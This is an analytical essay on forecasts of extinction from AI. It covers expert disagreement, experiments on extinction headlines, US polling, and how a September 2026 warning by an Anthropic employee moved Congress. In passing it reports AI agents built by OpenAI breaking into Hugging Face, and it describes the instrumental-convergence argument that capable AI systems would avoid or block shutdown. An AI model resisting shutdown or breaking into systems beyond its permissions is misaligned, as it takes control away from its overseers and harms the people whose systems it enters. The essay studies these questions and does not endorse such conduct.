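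Very little is known about how well anyone forecasts decades ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries' borders would change and which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the experts beat a simple projection from past rates on at least some questions, but they did much worse than they had over two years. The researchers had deliberately chosen subjects that change slowly and have well-known causes, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and extinction by AGI has neither feature.

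### Does knowing more make people worry more?

AI experts disagree about existential risk, and some may not know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers how well they knew ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

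The people who knew least about these ideas tended to be the least worried. Among those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 41% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated. That correlation was weak (−0.23), with differences in familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

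Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from ignorance of the research than from disagreement with it. This may well be true of people who think an off switch is enough and have never heard the argument that a capable system might prevent anyone from using it. Hearing this argument would give them a reason to be less confident.

But concern may also lead people to study the subject, a selection effect like the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. People who can explain what a "rising sign" is are more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that doubts about astrology come from ignorance. About ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, who were far more worried than the rest. If they also scored two points higher on the five-point scale for knowledge of instrumental convergence, that difference alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even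 if knowledge made no difference among everyone else.

Separating these explanations requires teaching randomly chosen people the arguments and seeing whether they change their minds. Field tried this on a small scale, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was weak, though, because each reading took under five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. People already interested in AI safety may also have been overrepresented, since only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied.

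The adversarial collaboration gave sceptics much more intensive exposure to the arguments, and their median estimate still hardly moved. Ignorance of the main arguments can't explain views like theirs, though it could explain the views of a machine-learning researcher who has never come across those arguments.

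## Does talk of extinction raise public concern or crowd out other harms?

Most people hear about the risk of extinction from AI mainly through the news. Some critics worry that these stories draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and faked videos, while some campaigners worry that the stories have hardly any effect.

### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out the critics' complaint as an argument with two premises:

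1. Talk of extinction increases investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies keep the discussion on future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing today.

The conclusion is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm.

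A 2023 editorial in Nature said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees such talk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks extinction by AI is very unlikely and says that dwelling on it draws attention away from what matters now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee agreed that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though the committee would not rule out a catastrophe. The paper also argues that people in rich countries who worry about future suffering may overlook present suffering in poorer countries, such as the effects of misinformation in Kenya.

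Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the alarm and the investment in generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates in their fields, and they usually played down the risks. Against the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not fixed, and that someone who becomes alarmed about AI may take more interest in all its harms. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harm but do nothing to prevent a takeover. One of the group, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is not a neutral party because it published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

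Price asks why we should not care about both kinds of risk. He adds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a reason to give extinction some attention even if other problems then get less, but it doesn't rule out that talk of extinction distracts from them.

### What five headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in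 the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
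| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a change that could be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran.

The headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the June participants rated this concern on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which could be chance. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of those harms. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance, but it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms as more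 likely.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers dismiss bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about how institutions divide their money and attention. The three main ratings were separate, so a participant could give every harm a nine, whereas a charity has a limited budget and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI's present harms. Its trustees might move $3 million of this to research on AI takeovers while still rating bias as just as serious as before, or their alarm might lead them to find an extra $3 million for that research. An experiment on readers can't show which is more common.

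The participants also answered soon after reading, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage, which the control group had lived through too.

Swoboda and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2023 analysis, which found that Google searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased. But interest in AI as a whole was rising sharply, so AI ethics could have held steady in searches while getting a smaller share of the attention. Nobody knows whether funding would have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

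### Which messages make people want to act

Campaigners have to choose which harms to talk about. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested messages with the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

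Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method only compares the messages with one another. Someone deeply moved by all 18 messages could give the same answers as someone moved by none. Messages about extinction came last, but that doesn't show that they have no effect, let alone that they put people off. The test also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

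Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, respondents would have picked the theme's messages as best about as often as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers that have no link to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. The first explanation can't fully account for the failure, because the messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, did better. The third fits the evidence better, since Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

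If messages about extinction barely change the public's views, they can hardly be crowding out its other worries. Any distraction would have to happen among officials, funders and journalists, whom neither study examined.

### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied how people respond when they listen to the case for AI existential risk for about an hour rather than read a headline. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and prompting him to explain his views further. The audience asked questions at the end.

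About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people could choose only from seven ranges and the median had to move a whole range or stay the same. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

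The audience was also unusual, having chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. They arrived with a median estimate ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question, although only the audience was asked to assume that nobody would interfere with the companies. There was no control group, so the study can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of an hour's thought or of pressure to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If many of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the effect. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study. Nobody has reported whether the change lasted.

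Responses differed by prior knowledge, and this difference is more informative than the overall change. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The groups are small, but this fits the adversarial collaboration, in which sceptics who already knew the arguments hardly changed their views. A public that has heard few of the arguments might be easier to persuade, at least in the short term.

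### One public, many majorities

Pollsters asked Americans about AI and extinction several times in 2026, and the results look contradictory. Large majorities were worried in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September Politico poll in which 2,064 adults rated the size of the risk. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted around the start of June.

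| Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| At least a significant risk | 37% | The Express Tribune |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| Almost certain that AI destroys humanity | 17% | The Express Tribune |
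| AI is one of my top two issues | 6% | Jain |

These answers don't necessarily conflict. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could truthfully say that they are concerned about it, that it is moderate, that they don't think extinction is likely, and that they vote based on food prices. A campaigner can therefore report that nearly three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival, while a sceptic can report that nearly three-quarters don't think extinction is likely. Some of the gap may reflect a real change in opinion, since The Argument's poll came before the leaders of several AI companies issued warnings in September.

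Jain's figures also suggest why extinction does so poorly as a campaign message. Of all voters surveyed, 27% thought extinction likely, but 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly. Since 6% ranked AI in their top two, most of them seem to have had other reasons.

People also worry about present harms at least as much as about extinction. In an undated YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so by themselves (33%). According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans do worry that AI will harm people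 on its own, but they want to slow its development rather than stop it.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many think the same of protecting workers. This suggests that fear of losing control had not crowded out much concern for jobs by October 2026. But respondents could rate everything near the top, as could participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

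### Are people more worried than they were?

Polls that repeat the same question give the most reliable comparisons. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By late 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. The warnings of 2023, including the open letter on extinction, evidently did not produce a lasting rise in concern.

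Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Over the same period, the share of conservatives who are concerned went from 45% to 44%.

Comparing polls that asked different questions could produce almost any trend. In another 2023 poll, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Quinnipiac's 73% is 27 points above the 46% from 2023 but only 3 points above this 70%. The 24-point gap between the two 2023 results is larger than the whole rise among liberals.

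The September warnings may have contributed to that rise, but party politics is another possible explanation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, before the warnings, Republicans were the more confident party, at 56% to 44%. President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed fears of extinction, and people's views of him may be shaping their views of AI.

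The size of the partisan gap also depends on the wording. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from later that month in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". That question covered every kind of risk, so the parties may disagree less about extinction than about AI in general.

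Opinion of AI had been worsening for other reasons too. Semafor reports a Gallup poll in which nearly four in ten Americans thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. On a similar question, Quinnipiac found a higher figure, 53%, which had hardly changed between March and the end of September. The warnings don't seem to have changed people's view of AI in their daily lives, whatever their effect on fear of extinction. About half of the Politico respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

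### Can fear of extinction weaken the case for preventing it?

Raising concern about extinction might not lead to more effort to prevent it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who come to see extinction as more likely become more impatient, and so less willing to spend money on anything whose benefits come later, including measures against extinction.

In their model, humanity has a chance M of dying out each year, and each person has a separate chance m of dying from other causes. For a selfish person, a benefit that arrives in t years is worth

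(1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t

of what it would be worth today. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can largely ignore m, because if the population is stable, someone will be born to enjoy the benefit in their place. Nobody will if humanity is extinct, so M still counts in full. Suppose such people are considering a sea wall that will be useful in 50 years. If they put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, the benefit keeps 95% of its value. At 2% a year, it keeps only 36%.

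The model leaves out every other reason for preferring the present. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted future rewards by about a third a year on average. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years would add about one percentage point to that annual rate, which few people would notice. The extra point might matter more to a government that uses a discount rate near 5%.

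The model also assumes that the risk is the same every year forever. At 1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and at 10%, about ten. Removing one year's risk adds one year in either case, so a tenfold greater danger gives no stronger reason to act. But a higher estimate would strengthen the case for prevention if the danger came in a single decade and then passed, as it might if people either lose control of the first superintelligence or learn to manage it. Removing a 10% risk would then save a tenth of the whole future, while removing a 1% risk would save a hundredth.

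Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe that a particular measure will work can support it while lowering their estimate of the risk. That would favour warnings that come with a remedy, though nobody has tested this on AI. Surveys show little sign of resignation so far. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85% over the same evening that the average risk estimate went up. However, respondents didn't have to pay anything to agree, and the model is about what people would be willing to pay.

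## Do extinction forecasts change what governments attend to?

Legislators and officials have time for only a few of the problems brought to them. Political scientists call the competition for that time agenda-setting. In one of the standard accounts, John Kingdon argued that an issue rises when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the political moment is right. A forecast of extinction can help people recognise a problem, but it doesn't provide a solution, such as a bill, or a political opening, such as an election result. It also competes for attention with accidents, attacks and other people's warnings.

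Advocates also compete for officials' time. Industry got 84 of the 97 senior-level meetings that the European Commission held about AI in 2023, while civil society groups got 12 and academics got one, according to a count cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an online essay by the head of a think tank that campaigns on AI risk.

Politicians can give an issue a lot of attention without changing the law. Anyone who claims that a forecast influenced policy therefore needs to say whether it changed what politicians discussed, proposed or enacted.

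### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Less than four months later, in September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament, according to Bareis and colleagues.

An effect on European law is harder to find. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement. Bareis and colleagues note that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a prominent signatory, became chair of a group working on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But Bengio is one of the world's most cited computer scientists, so the Commission might have wanted him even if he had not signed.

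The Center for AI Safety, which had issued the warning, also had a solution ready. It helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large developers legally liable. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Bareis and colleagues also believe that Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, moved concern about existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. This is doubtful. Andreessen wants AI development to speed up, and Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that by September 2026 Trump was resisting Musk's own calls for oversight.

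The US Senate also took up AI in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, sought bipartisan support for legislation but held much of the work in private. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this secrecy a consequential mistake. Whether or not secrecy was the reason, the country still had no mandatory national framework for AI companies three years later, according to Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*.

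Extinction was also largely absent from international discussions. The think-tank head's team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. About a third mentioned "cyber", but only 32 mentioned biological risks, 15 superintelligence and one a takeover. A word search misses submissions that describe loss of control in other terms, and the submissions show what organisations wanted governments to hear rather than what governments thought. But the essay reports a similar pattern at the last G7 summit, where child safety was the main AI risk discussed. The ministers' declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control.

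### Three weeks in September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that several current employees backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

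Politicians responded the next day. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked senators to meet about the danger. California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors should evaluate AI products.

By Thursday an AI safety bill from senators of both parties seemed close, and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it the following week. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as a fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-crafted tweets. According to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), he said that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough.

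By Friday 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. House leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on data centres.

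Some Democrats were sceptical too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same person still supported a select committee, partly because their own staff would not have to study AI and their office could pay less attention to it. Legislators can therefore back a measure without believing the forecast that prompted it, just as they could adopt the RAND team's advice on pandemics without expecting AI to cause one.

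On Sunday the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). On Monday the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, said that guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz contrast this with the president's view that Congress had no role (*Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, 2026).

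On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the election was "essentially shut". The next day, 107 House Democrats, about half of the party's House members, asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, the senators negotiating the bipartisan bill said their talks were at a standstill.

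### What was left by December

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the 3 November election, but the new Congress does not meet until January. The table shows how far the main proposals had got.

| Measure | Before Coxon's post | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on AI auditors | Already through the legislature | Enacted on 9 September |
| Bipartisan Senate bill on catastrophic risks | Senators were working on it by July | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
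| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Congress had discussed the idea | Unveiled on 23 September, with poor prospects |
| Select committee on AI | Not yet a prominent public proposal | Still a proposal in late November |

Of these, only the California bill had become law, and Coxon can't have inspired it. Newsom signed it a day after the post, so legislators must already have passed it.

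Coxon didn't start the bipartisan Senate bill either. Thune had said in July that it would address "catastrophic risks" (Geo News, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules*, 2026). In mid-September, negotiators were considering requiring AI companies to show they are taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It might therefore have left states that have strict rules with weaker ones, so the number of AI safety bills is a poor measure of how much protection people would get.

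When the talks stalled, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and January. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not yet agreed on a text.

Sanders and Casar's bill reflects the extinction forecasts most closely. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would ban such systems permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several AI company employees endorsed it, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome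 of the current path. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Support for a committee continued after the September alarm. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for one on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader to consider a select committee and complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly". One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for a joint House and Senate committee. As of 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to establish AI guardrails in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

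By November, leading Democrats were mostly giving reasons other than extinction for acting. In his letter, John Hickenlooper mentions entry-level jobs, energy bills, water shortages, war, blackouts and terrorism. He also asks the candidates to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves, in case such systems advance beyond human control, but he never mentions extinction. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that Van Hollen cited recent cyber disruptions and fears about AI hacking in his reply. Two letters can't represent the whole Senate, but they suggest that interest in AI lasted longer than interest in the forecast.

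### Forecast, break-ins, lobbying or election?

The timing is good evidence that the warning changed what politicians talked about. Dozens of them spoke up within three days, although the House wasn't sitting that week.

It is weaker evidence that the probability itself mattered. Hinton had been giving a 10% to 20% chance in public for some time, so Hubinger's figure was not new. This time, though, several people inside a leading AI company spoke up at once, and one of them had given up his job and shares to do so. The same figure from a professor might have had no effect.

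Events over the summer had also made the danger seem more real. AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Senator Josh Hawley sent a formal inquiry about the break-in the week of Coxon's post. Scribner's list of proposals already before Congress on 9 September includes a "Stop Rogue AI Act". The federal government's most forceful step came in June, before the warning, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two of its models offline.

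The break-ins and the forecast may have strengthened each other's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the break-ins alone would have led ten members of Congress to call for action, the forecast alone five, and both together 60. The forecast would then have added 50 members in a year with the break-ins but only five in a year without them. Both figures are correct, so anyone estimating the forecast's effect has to specify whether the break-ins also happened.

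Campaigners had also been lobbying for years. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Its claim that the number doubled roughly every five and a half months seems too fast. If a handful means five, reaching 40 takes three doublings, or about one every 14 months. Either way, some members already knew the subject when Coxon wrote his post. The companies were lobbying too, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements that same week.

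The election was eight weeks away, so politicians had a reason to speak but little time to legislate. All 107 signatories of the letter to Johnson were Democrats asking a Republican to hold votes, and they could embarrass him whether or not he agreed. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, so a voter angry about an electricity bill would count the same as one who feared extinction. The Democrats' victory may do more for AI legislation than any warning, but the warnings may have contributed to any concern about AI that helped them win.

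Most plausibly, the break-ins and the campaigners made a burst of attention possible, the warning set it off, and the election helped turn it into promises for 2027. The warning probably sped up the announcement of Sanders and Casar's bill and the calls for a select committee. Nothing suggests that it had led to a federal law by early December.

### How to isolate the effect of a forecast

Researchers could start by counting how often legislators spoke about or acted on extinction, hacking, jobs and data centres each week. If the warning mattered, the count for extinction should jump on 8 September while the others follow their earlier trends. Comparing Congress with the parliaments of countries that had no election that autumn would help separate the warning's effect from that of the campaign, but not from that of the break-ins, because legislators everywhere had heard about those.

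Finding out whether extinction forecasts change what governments attend to would take an experiment. Researchers could send legislators' offices a briefing on AI, randomly assigning each office a version that described a real break-in, gave an extinction forecast, did both or did neither. They could then compare how many offices asked for a meeting, and how many of the legislators made a statement or sponsored a bill over the next six months. Everyone in an office would need to get the same version, because colleagues talk to one another.

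Congress may be too small for an experiment on whether an extinction forecast makes offices more likely to ask for a meeting. If 10% of offices would ask without the forecast, and the 535 members were split into two equal groups, the forecast would have to raise that share to about 18% or 19% for the experiment to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. With the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, a rise to 12% would be enough.

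Experiments can test which messages get legislators' attention. In a study published in 2023, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff emailed thousands of state legislators about AI policy and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. The study compared styles of message rather than extinction forecasts, and a legislator who clicks on a link won't necessarily vote for a law. If the result carries over to forecasts, an account of one researcher's resignation might get as much attention as a careful probability estimate.

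### Doubt and alarm as political tools

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned that companies might one day promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the harm from smoking. Baum thought most of the scepticism at the time was honest, but he expected that using it politically would be effective because the subject is so uncertain and there are so many genuine sceptics to quote.

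Sincere doubts about extinction forecasts can serve political purposes that the people who raised them never intended. Narayanan and Kapoor make a serious argument that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, but a lobbyist could repeat it without caring whether it is true.

The events of September only partly fit Baum's prediction. The heads of several leading companies asked for rules or a slower pace, while some of the most prominent doubters were in the government. Michael may have had a motive to express doubt, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and the company had sued, but he may also have believed what he said. Companies can ask for regulation in general and still resist the rules that would cost them most, so their public statements don't prove Baum wrong.

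One of Jeffries' staff built an AI program that tracked other politicians' posts and drafted advice. After Coxon's warning, the program recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. According to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), Jeffries' office says he didn't know about the program and never used its material. The program's advice isn't evidence of what Jeffries thought, but any politician could follow it, since holding hearings shows concern without committing anyone to a law.

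Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* that talk of extinction also serves AI companies' interests, because it does them no harm in the near term. If AI stays under control, the companies keep profiting, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. In the meantime, they can fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding blame for present harms.

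Some evidence counts against this. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September after industry leaders called for slower development, and Sanders and Casar's bill would halt much of what the companies do. Coxon had a financial interest in staying quiet. However, the fall in shares came six days after the extinction warning, and investors were reacting to the calls for a slowdown. A company might also accept a brief fall in its share price in exchange for a lasting reputation as the responsible one.

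Müller and Spielkamp also describe how worried philanthropists gained access to politicians. A fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy, the organisation for which Carlsmith wrote his report, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators Schumer chose to lead the Senate's work on AI. The placement is evidence of access, but it doesn't show whether the fellow changed what Heinrich did.

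A speaker's motives are a reason to give less weight to their word, but they don't show whether an argument that anyone can check is sound. Someone who stops trusting Hubinger because of his employer, or Michael because of his employer's quarrel with Anthropic, still has to assess the argument that AI is dangerous.

Fear of sounding extreme can unintentionally make official discussions too reassuring. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, almost all think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely in private obscure it in public. About ten organisations named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation because they worried that officials would otherwise dismiss all of it. The think-tank head's own organisation declined to sign. The anonymous Democrat's remark about credibility suggests that the worry has some basis. But if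 everyone who believes the risk is 20% leaves it out, an official who reads every submission will conclude that nobody is worried.

### When a narrower range weakens the case for acting

More precise science can also make officials less willing to act. Climate scientists estimate how much the world would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and in 2021 it narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C. In *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*, Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2026) find that a policymaker who took both reports at face value would have been less willing to act after the second, because the range was narrower.

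A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the warming, so that twice the warming does four times the damage. The expected damage is then

(average warming)² + variance,

where the variance measures how uncertain the warming is. If two reports both expect 3°C but the second is more precise, the variance falls and the expected damage falls with it. The second report has made the worst outcomes less likely, and these do so much damage that the equal loss of mild outcomes doesn't make up for it.

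But Freeman and colleagues find that the effect may reverse if policymakers combine the evidence with what they already believed. Suppose a sceptical minister expects 2°C of warming, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.75°C. A report with an estimate of 3°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C should move the minister only to 2.2°C. If the report's standard deviation were also 0.75°C, its estimate should count as much as the minister's own and move the minister to 2.5°C.

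| Expected damage (arbitrary units) | After the vague report | After the precise report |
|---|---|---|
| Minister who takes the report at face value | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| Sceptical minister who combines it with a prior belief | 5.3 | 6.5 |

The precise report reassures the first minister and worries the second. Both are reasoning correctly from what they believe.

The first effect only partly applies to AI. Extinction would be equally bad whether its probability had been 1% or 20%, so the expected loss depends on the average probability, not the spread around it. If an expert panel narrowed its range from 1–19% to 8–12% and the average stayed at 10%, an official who accepted the panel's figures should be just as willing to act as before.

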